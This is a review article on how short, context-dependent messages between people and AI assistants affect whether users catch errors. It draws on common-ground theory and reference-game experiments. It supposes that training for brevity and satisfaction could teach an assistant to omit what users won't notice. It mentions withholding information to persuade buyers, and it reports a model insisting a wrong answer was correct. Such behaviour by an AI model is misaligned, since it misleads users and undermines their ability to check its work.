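# Short, context-dependent communication between people and AI assistants, and how it affects the detection of errors

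## What a compressed exchange is and what counts as catching an error

A compressed exchange is one whose messages are short because each side expects the other to fill in the rest from shared context. Old friends talk this way, and so do colleagues after a few years on one project. People now also write this way to AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, especially those with persistent memory. These assistants store information about a user and use it in later sessions. Short messages save typing and reading, but they also contain fewer words that could reveal a mistake, so they may affect how many of an assistant's errors the user notices.

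In a constructed example, a project manager writes to an assistant with persistent memory, "Send the usual update, but leave out Denver." The assistant retrieves a recipient list that it stored in the spring. In June, the manager added a new colleague to the list in her mail program, but the stored copy didn't change. Her company has both an office and a client in Denver, and she meant the client. The assistant leaves out the office, emails everyone else on the old list, including the client, and replies "Done." She reads the reply and doesn't check what was sent.

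A short request leaves the assistant to work out what the user wants, and here it gets that wrong. A short reply, like the one here, leaves the user to work out what the assistant did. If the assistant had answered the same eight words with the date of the list and the names it had dropped, both mistakes would still have happened, but the manager could have seen them. If she had specified which Denver she meant and again got back only "Done," the client would have received nothing, and she still couldn't have seen from the reply that the list was out of date.

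### What the two sides share

Common ground is what both parties know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of a man who says "my dogs" and means his feet. The remark works only if he and his listener reach the mutual belief that he means his feet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes common ground, which must be mutual, from information that people merely happen to share. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to both in one message, her visit becomes common ground between them. An assistant's memory can easily create a situation like the one with separate emails. Suppose it holds a note, from a session the manager has long forgotten,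 that the Denver client has put its contract on hold. She knows about the hold, but when she types "leave out Denver," she has no reason to assume that the assistant does too.

In the simplest model in the philosopher Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), common ground is common belief: everyone believes a proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes, or takes for granted instead of asserting, whatever she believes to be common belief, and she can be wrong about that. The manager presupposes that there is one usual update with one usual list, and that "Denver" refers to the client.

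Listeners often fill such gaps without comment, which philosophers call accommodation. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but he can add this to what they both take for granted. He runs little risk of error because Alice presumably knows whether she has a sister. An assistant that fills in "the usual update" makes a similar adjustment on weaker grounds, because the manager's words imply that a usual list exists but don't specify which one.

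People cannot carry an endless stack of beliefs in their heads. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 30 separate propositions for two people with only four levels of the stack, and more than 11,000 for ten people. He finds a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis more plausible. Lewis proposed that a proposition is common ground when both parties have information about some basis for it, such as an agreement they made aloud, and that basis indicates to each of them both the proposition and that the other has the basis too. His account identifies the problem with the list fairly well. The manager's basis for "usual" was the mailing as she had last corrected it, while the assistant had only the spring copy, and the word fits either.

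Clark also distinguishes communal common ground, which people have as members of a community (English speakers can expect each other to know that Denver is a city), from personal common ground, which comes from experiences that particular people had together. He argues that chatbots can establish only limited personal common ground because they lack a biography. Persistent memory changes this somewhat, since the assistant can retrieve a record of earlier sessions with the user. But a record that the user has forgotten or never saw gives only the assistant a basis for common ground. This theory is based mainly on conversation between people. Applying it to software is an inference, and a slightly awkward one where the theory involves beliefs, which an assistant may or may not have.

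### How much understanding is enough

Grounding means establishing that the other party has understood a message well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan split it into two phases. First one person presents an utterance, then the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation they quote, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks back, "have a car?", he says "yeah," and only then does she answer no. On their account, he had not managed to ask the question when he first uttered it.

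Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding as well as for objections, because people who waited only for objections would often accept things they had little justification for accepting. The most common forms of positive evidence are an acknowledgement such as "uh huh," continued attention, and a next turn that fits what came before. "Done" is a next turn that fits a request, but it fits every reading of this request equally well. The assistant would have sent the same word if it had dropped the client, so the manager can't tell from the reply whether it did.

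How much evidence people want depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan's standard is understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes," which partners try to reach with little effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that partners minimise their joint effort, counting both partners' work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This explains why a speaker will offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, since two rough turns can take less effort than one perfect turn. Typing takes more effort than talking, so people who type use fewer words. Understanding also gets harder when clues to the context are missing, as in email, where the recipient has to remember what a message answers.

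With an assistant, the balance of effort probably shifts. The manager has to type her message but hardly notices the work of interpreting it, which gives her a reason to write less than she would to a colleague. She would notice a question such as "which Denver?", since she would have to spend another turn answering it. Partners can also differ in how sure they need to be that a message has been understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching a five-year-old a game, where the boy is sure he understands long before his father is. In the Denver exchange, the assistant accepts an interpretation it can act on, while the manager would have wanted more certainty before a client got a mailing she meant to withhold.

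### Why brevity and dependence on context differ

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of Quantity, speakers should make their contribution "as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange, and no more informative than that. In his example, when someone repairing a car needs four screws, a helper should pass over exactly that many, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the ban on saying too much, since excess information might only waste time, though it might also mislead hearers who look for a point in it.

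Grice's advice to "be brief" belongs to a separate maxim, Manner, which concerns how people say things. Quantity ties the amount of information to what the exchange requires, which a speaker has to judge partly from common ground. "Done" is enough only if the manager and the assistant agree on the list and on Denver. Grice adds that someone who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. A reader who expects cooperation will take a bare "Done" to mean that nothing else was worth mentioning.

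Brevity and dependence on context are therefore separate properties. "Convert 40 miles to kilometres" is five words long and needs no shared history. The manager could instead have written: "Please send out the same update that we normally send, in the same format as last time, to everyone who usually gets it, but leave out Denver for the reasons we discussed on Tuesday." That message uses 34 words instead of eight and still doesn't identify which list or which Denver the manager means. Changing "Denver" to "the Denver client" adds only two words and makes clear which Denver is meant.

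Messages also depend on context to different degrees. Even a complete, grammatical sentence can depend on it, as in Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice." A hearer still needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a workshop tool. Word count is therefore a poor measure of how much a message leaves to the reader, and a longer reply helps only if the added words clarify something the two sides might understand differently.

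### Three kinds of error

Studying whether users catch errors requires a definition of error that does not depend on anyone noticing, since otherwise users would catch every error by definition. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a conceptual synthesis of nine research fields that reports no experiment, provides such a definition for misunderstandings. Under this definition, a misunderstanding exists when the listener arrives at a meaning other than the one the speaker had in mind, and the difference is large enough to change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Whether anyone detects the misunderstanding, and whether anyone then resolves it, are separate questions.

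Abbaschian also distinguishes the size of a divergence from how easily people can recover from it. A large distortion may produce obvious inconsistencies, while a small one can have serious consequences and still leave the conversation looking ordinary. The Denver mix-up is small in that sense, since it involved one word with two plausible referents and a reply that looked normal.

Assistants also make errors that involve no misunderstanding, so it helps to separate three kinds. In a wrong statement or action, the assistant reads the request correctly but gets the facts or the execution wrong, as when it mails the update to the spring list. In a misread request, the assistant does something the user did not ask for, possibly without a flaw, as when it drops the office. An omission is something the user needed that is missing from the request as understood, the work done or the reply. The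 reply "Done" omits both the age of the list and the choice between two Denvers.

These kinds of error overlap. Using the stale list is a wrong action, and it also leads to an omission, because the new colleague gets no update. The kinds are still worth separating because the manager catches each one differently. She can check a wrong action against the facts and a misreading against her own intention, but to catch an omission she has to think of the missing item herself.

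### Measuring detection

Suppose that the user either accepts each reply or treats it as faulty. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong replies that she recognises as wrong before she relies on the result. In the Denver case the mail has gone out before "Done" appears, so even a hit would only let her limit the damage. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct replies that she treats as wrong. Measuring detection requires both rates, because a user who distrusts every reply scores 100% on each but can't tell good replies from bad ones any better than a user who accepts everything.

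An undetected error is one that the user does not notice before relying on the result. If e is the share of replies that contain an error, the rate of undetected errors is

e(1 − h)

The following numbers are hypothetical and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Per 1,000 replies (hypothetical) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 5% | 3% |
| Share of errors caught, h | 60% | 20% |
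| Wrong replies | 50 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 6 |
| Errors undetected | 20 (2.0%) | 24 (2.4%) |

Assistant B makes fewer errors than A, but its users miss more of them. For B to do as well as A on this measure, its users would have to catch a third of its errors. A gap like this could arise if B's replies were shorter and showed less of what it had done, or if its good record led users to over-rely on it (accept its output when it is wrong). The arithmetic does not show that either happens, but it does show that an assistant's accuracy alone is not enough to determine how many errors its users miss.

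If A's user also wrongly suspects 10% of the 950 correct replies, she raises 95 false alarms alongside her 30 hits. About three quarters of her suspicions are then mistaken, and she might reasonably decide to check less.

The single figure h can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose A's 5% error rate consists of 2 percentage points of wrong actions, of which users catch 90%, 2 points of misread requests, of which they catch 60%, and 1 point of omissions, of which they catch none. The overall hit rate is still 60% and the undetected rate 2.0%, but omissions are a fifth of all errors and half of the undetected ones. The formula also doesn't include the consequences of errors, so a missed typo counts the same as a client reading an update that the manager meant to withhold.

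Measuring h for real users requires an independent count of errors, which complaints in the chat do not provide. The manager might spot the client's name in her sent mail and apologize to the recipient without telling the assistant. She has caught the error, but the chat log contains only her request and "Done." Errors that nobody notices are even harder to count. Abbaschian observes that evidence is strongest for misunderstandings that correction reveals and weakest for those that go unnoticed.

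## How shared history shortens messages, between people and with AI models

"The usual update" works as a request only because the manager and the assistant have dealt with the same mailing before. Such a phrase is a convention, a short expression that two partners have settled on for a particular thing through repeated use. Researchers study how conventions form by using reference games, in which one partner describes an item so that the other can pick it out of a set.

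*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) describes the standard repeated version. Both players see the same pictures in different orders, so they can't identify a picture by its position. Only the describer knows which picture is the target, and the matcher has to pick it out from the describer's description. The describer then sees the matcher's choice, and the matcher learns whether it was right. The same pictures recur, so researchers can compare how many words a pair needs for a picture the first time and the fifth time, and how often the matcher chooses correctly.

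### How a description gets shorter

In early versions of the game, run by Krauss and Weinheimer in the 1960s, people described unfamiliar patterns to each other over the telephone and needed fewer words as the conversation went on (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*). Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs later used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that have no agreed names. They found that partners settle on a name together, with the describer proposing one and the matcher accepting or questioning it. Over repeated trials, the descriptions became shorter and took fewer turns. They also changed from "a" to "the," which presupposes what the earlier descriptions had explained.

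The same thing happens when people type. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people matched pictures of baskets in a text chat. One pair tried several descriptions of an odd-looking basket in the first two rounds and by the third had settled on "scary rodent," a label that came partly from the matcher's words. Another describer wrote "the one we worked hard on last time."

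People shorten messages mostly by leaving words out. When Hua and colleagues compared successive descriptions of the same everyday object, people had dropped a phrase and kept the rest in 66% of the changes. In 19% they rephrased, as when "the mattress that is filled with liquid" becomes "the liquid-filled mattress." In the remaining 15% they switched to a different feature of the object. Dropping a phrase is probably the safest change, since the listener has already understood the words that remain.

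Not everyone shortens their messages, though. Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5% of their 200 games because the describers kept changing their wording, apparently thinking the rules required it. These describers wrote more, and their partners guessed less accurately. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also reports describers who kept changing their wording, and listeners took longer to respond to them.

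### How much outsiders understand

A name that two people have worked out together may mean little to anyone else. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, studied recordings of 42 pairs who talked about a board of 20 tangram pieces. By the end of a session, the pairs used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start. To see how much of the shared wording came from a pair's history together, the researchers created artificial pairs by matching a round from one conversation with a round from another, in which someone else described the same shape at about the same stage. In the real pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used. The odds of such a turn were almost seven times as high as in the artificial pairs, so people evidently don't all come up with the same names for the shapes.

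Listening to a conversation helps people understand its descriptions, but less than taking part does. In experiments that Schober and Clark published in 1989, as summarised by Zeng and colleagues, overhearers improved over the rounds but did worse than the matchers, who could check with the describer what a description meant. When another team gave transcripts of human games to vision-language models (models that process pictures as well as text), the models did much worse than the human overhearers had and didn't improve.

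If this carries over to assistants, a colleague who takes over the manager's work and finds "the usual update" in the chat history may not be able to tell what it covered. An assistant that retrieves notes from an old session could also understand them more like an overhearer than a partner, even if it took part in that session. This last point is an inference, since none of these experiments involved an assistant's stored notes.

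### People paired with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested what happens when a language model replaces one of the two players. Undergraduates played 50 rounds with one partner, either another student or OpenAI's model GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell them which. Each of the game's ten tangrams came up once in every block of ten rounds, and the partners swapped roles after each round. The matcher had to choose after a single description, without asking questions, and both players then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice. The researchers kept data from 109 students and also ran games between two copies of GPT-5.

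| Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

The students playing with each other cut their messages by 70% while their error rate fell from 19% to 7%. Messages can therefore get shorter without causing more misunderstanding, at least when both partners have tried the words out together. The mixed pairs did far better than the 10% success rate expected by chance with ten figures, but they still failed about 30% of the time in the last block.

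Some of the trouble came from how students and GPT-5 described the figures. When two students played, 68% of descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater." Between two copies of GPT-5, only 5% were, and the rest were largely geometric. When students played with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then didn't adopt. Describers normally kept more of their earlier wording if it had led the matcher to guess right. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, a right guess made no significant difference, so a student who had understood one of its descriptions couldn't count on seeing it again.

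In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to remove these differences by giving GPT-5 additional instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In one of their examples, "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts becomes just "leaping dancer." They compared 39 games with this version, 39 with the original GPT-5 and 32 between two people.

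With the instructions, messages in the mixed games were about as long as those between two people, and GPT-5 again kept more of its wording after a success. Accuracy rose slightly compared with the original version, but both accuracy and the overlap in wording from one description of a figure to the next stayed well below the levels of human pairs. However, two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and highly accurate, although that comparison was not part of the planned analysis.

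Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build conventions on them. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it by ruling out alternatives, and some other difference between people and GPT-5 may be responsible. There is stronger evidence that a model can write messages as short as a long-time partner's without being understood as well.

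Players may also find it hard to tell the humanlike version from a person. Of the students who played with it, 59% believed that their partner was a person, compared with 12% of those who played with the original GPT-5 and 84% of those who played with real people. The students judged their partner as a whole after the game, so the result doesn't show whether they noticed particular misunderstandings.

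### When descriptions shrink and accuracy falls

Zeng and colleagues let partners chat freely, unlike Jones and colleagues, whose game allowed no questions. The describer saw 12 baskets in a set order and had to get the matcher to put the same baskets in that order, with a few extra baskets mixed in to make the last choices harder. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles. The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off so that it would answer quickly. Eighty-nine pairs finished.

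| Describer and matcher in Zeng and colleagues | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Change in accuracy per round | Change in descriptive words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −37 |
| Person, GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | −32 |
| GPT-5.2, person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −37 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | −2 (not significant) |

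The third row most resembles an assistant's short replies, since the model writes and the person has to work out what it means. GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions about as fast as human describers did. But while human pairs became more accurate, the accuracy of pairs with GPT-5.2 as the describer fell by about 15 percentage points a round. At that rate, a pair that began at 85% would be at about 39% by the fourth round. The total number of words in the chat did not fall significantly, so the pairs didn't save much effort.

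Most of the shortening came in the second round. In the third and fourth, GPT-5.2 kept introducing new words for baskets it had already described. A convention needs wording that is stable as well as short, because the matcher has to recognise the expression from last time. Someone who looked only at the length of these descriptions would have thought a convention was forming.

Brevity doesn't fully explain the drop, however. Zeng and colleagues also found that after the first round GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so the matcher could understand a description perfectly and still put the wrong basket in that position. In the terms of the first section, such an error is a wrong statement rather than a misread request.

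One of the dialogues that Zeng and colleagues reproduce contains such errors. In the first two rounds, the matcher asked about the band below a basket's rim and chose correctly both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket, one with a cat's face on its lid, and the matcher placed it and typed "done." The matcher could not have detected the mistake from the description, because it fitted a real basket on the screen. In the fourth round, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the matcher had placed earlier. The matcher could catch this mistake only because the basket's earlier placement was visible on the screen. The matcher objected, but GPT-5.2 replied that the basket was correct for the current position, and the pair made another error.

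Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often matchers noticed such mistakes. They recorded accuracy, effort, wording and opinions of the partner, and they have not yet analysed all the transcripts for repair, the moves that expose or fix a misunderstanding. Some matchers seemed to decide that asking GPT-5.2 questions was no use, and they stopped. After the game, matchers rated whether the collaboration had improved, giving an average of 2.12 out of 5 with GPT-5.2 and 4.88 with human partners. So many of those paired with GPT-5.2 knew that the game had gone badly. But they had reviewed feedback between rounds, and their low ratings may reflect that more than anything they noticed while choosing.

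This condition had only 17 pairs, and newer models may do better than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which both date from 2025. The results for two copies of a model also depend on the set-up. Such pairs climbed to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game but fell from 92% to 77% in Zeng and colleagues' game. Zeng and colleagues saw no steady fall in a few more games with reasoning turned on, but they played each version at most twice.

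Repeated wording is not good evidence of a convention between models either. Wang and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5 copies play a version of their tangram game and found shared wording in about 98% of turns. They found just as much when they combined turns from copies that had never played each other. GPT-5's turns were about 59 words long, compared with 7 for people, so some overlap was almost inevitable. The pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, though failures became more common late in the game.

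### Short descriptions that a model has to read

When a person describes and a model matches, the exchange looks more like a short request. In Zeng and colleagues' game, this arrangement began with the lowest accuracy and took more words and turns than any other. People did try to shorten their descriptions. One adopted GPT-5.2's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket and by the last round wrote only that it was the front-facing rabbit with feet. GPT-5.2 found the right basket but mentioned the rabbit's red eyes again in its confirmation. Zeng and colleagues count such confirmations as wasted effort, because no other basket looked much like this one. Confirmations may still be useful when a request is ambiguous.

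Hua and colleagues' games provide more encouraging evidence. Participants described objects to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, although the instructions led them to think their partner was a person. The objects were household items, such as a dustpan, shown in related sets of four, and describers were not allowed to use their names. Among the describers the researchers kept, descriptions shrank to about 17 characters by the sixth repetition, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose.

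A model can evidently follow a person's shortened descriptions when the items are few and familiar. People's requests to assistants probably also vary in how easy they are to follow. "Convert 40 miles to kilometres" should cause no trouble, but "leave out Denver" easily can.

### Feedback that users rarely get

In all the games with people described so far, the players found out whether they were right. Jones and colleagues told them after every round, and Zeng and colleagues let them review the results after each set of 12 baskets. This feedback probably helps make conventions reliable. If "the dancer" fails, the describer knows it was too short and can add detail next time.

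Users of assistants rarely get such feedback. The manager may have shortened a full instruction to "the usual update" after three mailings went out without complaint, but a colleague who never received one of them would have had no reason to complain. In the games, people and GPT-5 often misunderstood each other even with feedback after every round. They would be unlikely to do better without it, although none of these experiments tested that.

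The games also measure an error rate, like e in the first section, but not the hit rate, h. The error rate can be measured because the researchers know which item the describer was supposed to mean. But the matcher in Jones and colleagues' game had to pick a figure and couldn't say that the description seemed wrong. The feedback then revealed every error, so the players had none left to catch.

In a study by Poelitz and colleagues, forty people solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One partner knew the target pattern and gave instructions, and the other built it from a set of 24 pieces. In half of the games, the partner giving instructions could see a snapshot of the other's work. These pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly than pairs who had only the chat. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition, even though the same pieces recurred.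 A user who reads "Done" and doesn't open the result is in much the same position as an instructor without the snapshot.

### Training models to use shorter expressions

Since models don't reliably form conventions with people by themselves, some researchers have trained them to. Hua and colleagues took examples from 2,000 television scripts in which characters mention something at length and later refer to it more briefly. They trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for a later one. Without the training on first mentions, a model might learn to talk to someone it had just met as if they shared a history.

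In a word game with six repetitions, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26% and Llama's by 14%, and accuracy rose, though the listener was another language model. In a more realistic test, where the models completed answers based on a document, the trained models used the shorter expression more often than the original models did. An AI judge compared the length of the expressions, and nobody tested whether a reader would have understood them.

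Vaduguru and colleagues tested their models with people. Their method needs no human conversations. A speaker model writes four candidate descriptions of a target picture, and a listener model guesses the picture from each of them. If V is the set of candidates and |u| is the number of words in description u, the preferred description is

u* = the u in V with the smallest |u| among those that led the listener to the target

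Training then makes the speaker more likely to produce u* than any candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess. Suppose the candidates have 12, 8, 6 and 3 words, and the listener guesses right from all but the shortest. Then u* is the six-word description, because it is the shortest one that led to a right guess.

People then played as listeners, choosing from four pictures and getting feedback after each guess. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to versions not trained for brevity. Since their accuracy was rising too, they were presumably faster because the descriptions had become easier to use, and not just because they had stopped reading carefully.

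The version that Vaduguru and colleagues trained for both success and brevity was less accurate than one they trained only for success, though its messages were much shorter. When they trained a model only for brevity, a simulated listener did little better than guess. The combined version falls between these two, and how much accuracy it loses depends on how the training weighs a failed message against a long one.

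The effect of training an assistant to be brief would also depend on how developers measure success. In a picture game, the listener either picks the target or doesn't. A short reply to a real user can seem successful because the user doesn't notice what it left out. If developers rewarded both user satisfaction and brevity, they could train an assistant to leave out whatever users won't notice is missing. Vaduguru and colleagues mention a related risk, that a model could persuade someone to buy a product in a short conversation by withholding important information about it. Neither problem can arise in their game, because the listener finds out the answer each time.

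### Directive messages in working teams

This doesn't mean that people should talk to an assistant as they would to a colleague. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where the agent could send messages, edit text and choose or generate images. The teams made 11,024 ads. Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker than human teams did, and their ads had better text but worse images.

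People also wrote differently to the AI agent. The human-AI teams had a 24% higher share of messages about content and process, such as instructions, suggestions and plans, while the human teams had a 23% higher share of social and emotional messages. Human-AI teams with more task-oriented communication made better ads, and human teams with more personal communication were more productive. People working with an AI agent may therefore lose little by skipping the small talk that helps human partners work together.

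This second finding is a correlation, because Ju and Aral assigned partners at random but let people choose how to write. Those who gave clear instructions may also have been better at the job, or they may have given more instructions because the work was already going well. Ju and Aral's summary nevertheless describes the link as if the messages had produced the better ads.

Task-oriented communication is also not necessarily short. People in the human-AI teams sent 56% more messages than those in the human teams, and an instruction such as "put the date in the headline and keep the second image" is directive without depending much on shared history. The study measured the quality of the finished ads, but not how many of the agent's mistakes people overlooked while making them. To find out whether terse instructions help or hurt, researchers would have to randomly assign both the partner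 and the style of the messages.

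## How people and models overestimate what they share

If a manager types "leave out Denver" to a colleague who looks after the Denver client, the colleague will almost certainly drop that client from the mailing. An assistant whose notes refer mostly to the Denver office may misunderstand the same message. A sender has to decide how much to write by estimating how the reader will interpret it. If she overestimates what they share, she writes too little and has no reason to suspect that the message is incomplete.

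### When a short message is worth the risk

The rational speech act model, a mathematical model of how speakers choose their words, treats this as a trade-off. In a simple version, a speaker who wants to convey the meaning m in the context C chooses the utterance u that maximises

ln L(m | u, C) − cost(u)

L is the chance that the listener recovers m from u in that context, and the cost is the effort of producing the words. The natural logarithm of L, ln L, is zero when the listener is certain to understand, and it falls more and more steeply as L gets smaller.

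Suppose the manager is choosing between "Denver" and "the Denver client," and the two extra words cost 0.1. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Chance that the assistant understands | "Denver" | "the Denver client" | Gain from the longer phrase | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the manager estimates it | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| In the assistant's actual context | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.1 |

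The gain is the difference between the two logarithms. By the manager's estimate, the gain from the longer phrase is smaller than the extra effort of writing it, so "Denver" is a sensible choice for the reader she has in mind. In the context the assistant actually has, the gain would be almost twelve times the effort.

With these numbers, the longer phrase is the better choice whenever the chance of "Denver" succeeding is below about 90% (0.99 × e^−0.1). So the manager needs to notice that success is well short of certain, but she doesn't need to know the exact chance. If typing were harder and the penalty for the extra words were 0.5, the longer phrase would be better only when the chance was below about 60%.

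The formula leaves out how much damage a misunderstanding does. Getting the wrong sandwich counts the same as sending a client a confidential update, unless the speaker gives L more weight when the stakes are high. Speakers may also pay less attention to L than the model assumes. *Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success* (Ferreira, 2008) describes evidence that speakers rarely avoid ambiguous sentences and seem to choose whatever is easy for them to say.

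A single failure also doesn't prove that the speaker misjudged anything. Even if the manager's 0.95 were correct, one message in twenty would go wrong. To find out whether people overestimate L, researchers have to compare predicted and actual understanding over many messages.

### How often people think others understand them

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences to a listener while trying to convey one meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle," for example, either person could be on the bicycle. Speakers expected to get the meaning across 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the time.

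Speakers could tell to some extent whether they had been understood, but they missed almost half of their failures. They thought they had succeeded in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, and thought they had failed in 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. In the terms of the first section, they detected failures of their own messages with a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 12%.

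Knowing what she means may make it hard for a speaker to imagine how her sentence sounds to someone who doesn't, but this can't fully explain why speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who knew the intended meaning, and they did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they pick the numbers themselves.

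The speakers overestimated themselves more when the ambiguity was in the structure of a sentence than when it was in a single word. Henly suggested this was because they realised intonation couldn't settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. The finding may not apply to the manager's "Denver", even though it is a single ambiguous word, because the speakers knew both meanings and were trying to convey one of them, whereas the manager never thinks of the office.

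*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) tested how overconfident people are when communication is very likely to fail. In each of 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, the partners sat back to back while one said 12 ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four meanings that both could see on a list. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of an affair or anger at someone who was half an hour late. The researchers then played recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but had the phrases and possible meanings in English.

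| Listeners in Lau and colleagues | Understanding expected by speakers | Understanding expected by listeners | Actual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 50% | 65% | 35% |

A listener who guessed at random would have been right 25% of the time. Speakers expected less of the Americans, but they didn't lower their estimates enough. The listeners overestimated even more than the speakers did, although they didn't know the right answer and so couldn't have been misled by it. Lau and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2005 study of email by Kruger and colleagues. People who wrote sarcastic messages overestimated how obvious their sarcasm was, and the recipients overestimated how well they had understood.

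The results for the Mandarin pairs can also be used to calculate how many misunderstandings each side suspected. The listeners misunderstood 56% of the phrases. They thought they had understood 85%, and they were wrong about 54% of those. So they suspected only about 18% of their misunderstandings, and wrongly doubted about 11% of the phrases they had understood. The speakers suspected nearly 40% of the misunderstandings and wrongly doubted about 20% of the phrases that were understood. In roughly half of the misunderstandings, neither partner suspected anything.

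People's confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. The average correlation was 0.17 for the Mandarin-speaking listeners and 0.23 for the speakers. Someone who rechecked only the messages they felt unsure about would therefore miss many that were misunderstood.

Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to one-way messages such as emails and texts, but more tentatively to conversation, where people can ask questions. But the experiment may understate the problem in some situations, because its participants knew that every phrase was ambiguous, and people get no such warning in ordinary life.

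Feedback can also mislead. Lau and colleagues tell the story of Y. Bassok, who spelled his surname for a travel agent over the phone. She heard the last two letters as "OK," replied "OK" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass. Her reply seemed to confirm the name, just as an assistant's "Done" seems to confirm that it has left out the client.

Professionals with a lot at stake also overestimate how well they communicate. Lau and colleagues describe a 2010 hospital study by Chang and colleagues in which interns briefed their replacements at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the replacement did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important. The interns nevertheless rated the handovers as high quality.

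### Why familiarity can make it worse

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) found in *The closeness-communication bias* that knowing each other well raises people's expectations of understanding each other more than it improves their actual understanding.

In the first experiment, a student listened to instructions from a friend or a stranger and moved objects around a grid of 16 slots. The listener could see into every slot, but five were hidden from the speaker. In one arrangement, both could see a computer mouse but only the listener could see a toy mouse, so "the mouse" had to mean the computer mouse. The listeners had practised both roles to make sure they understood this.

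Eye tracking showed that listeners looked at the hidden object about equally often with a friend (63%) and with a stranger (65%), but they were then slower to correct themselves with a friend. They moved the hidden object in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger.

Savitsky and colleagues then studied speakers, using the kind of phrases that Lau and colleagues later adapted. Sixty students took part with a close friend or partner. Twenty-four couples, married for 14 years on average, also took part. In each session, two pairs sat in a circle facing away from one another. A speaker said ten phrases to the other three and then guessed how many each had understood.

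Both groups of speakers overestimated their success more with the person close to them than with the strangers. The students' friends did only marginally better than strangers. Spouses did not do statistically significantly better than strangers, yet on a scale from 0 to 10, speakers rated their confidence that they had been understood at 6.27 for spouses and 5.00 for strangers. Listeners were also more confident about their spouse's phrases than about strangers' phrases (6.17 against 5.18). Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was correlated with accuracy.

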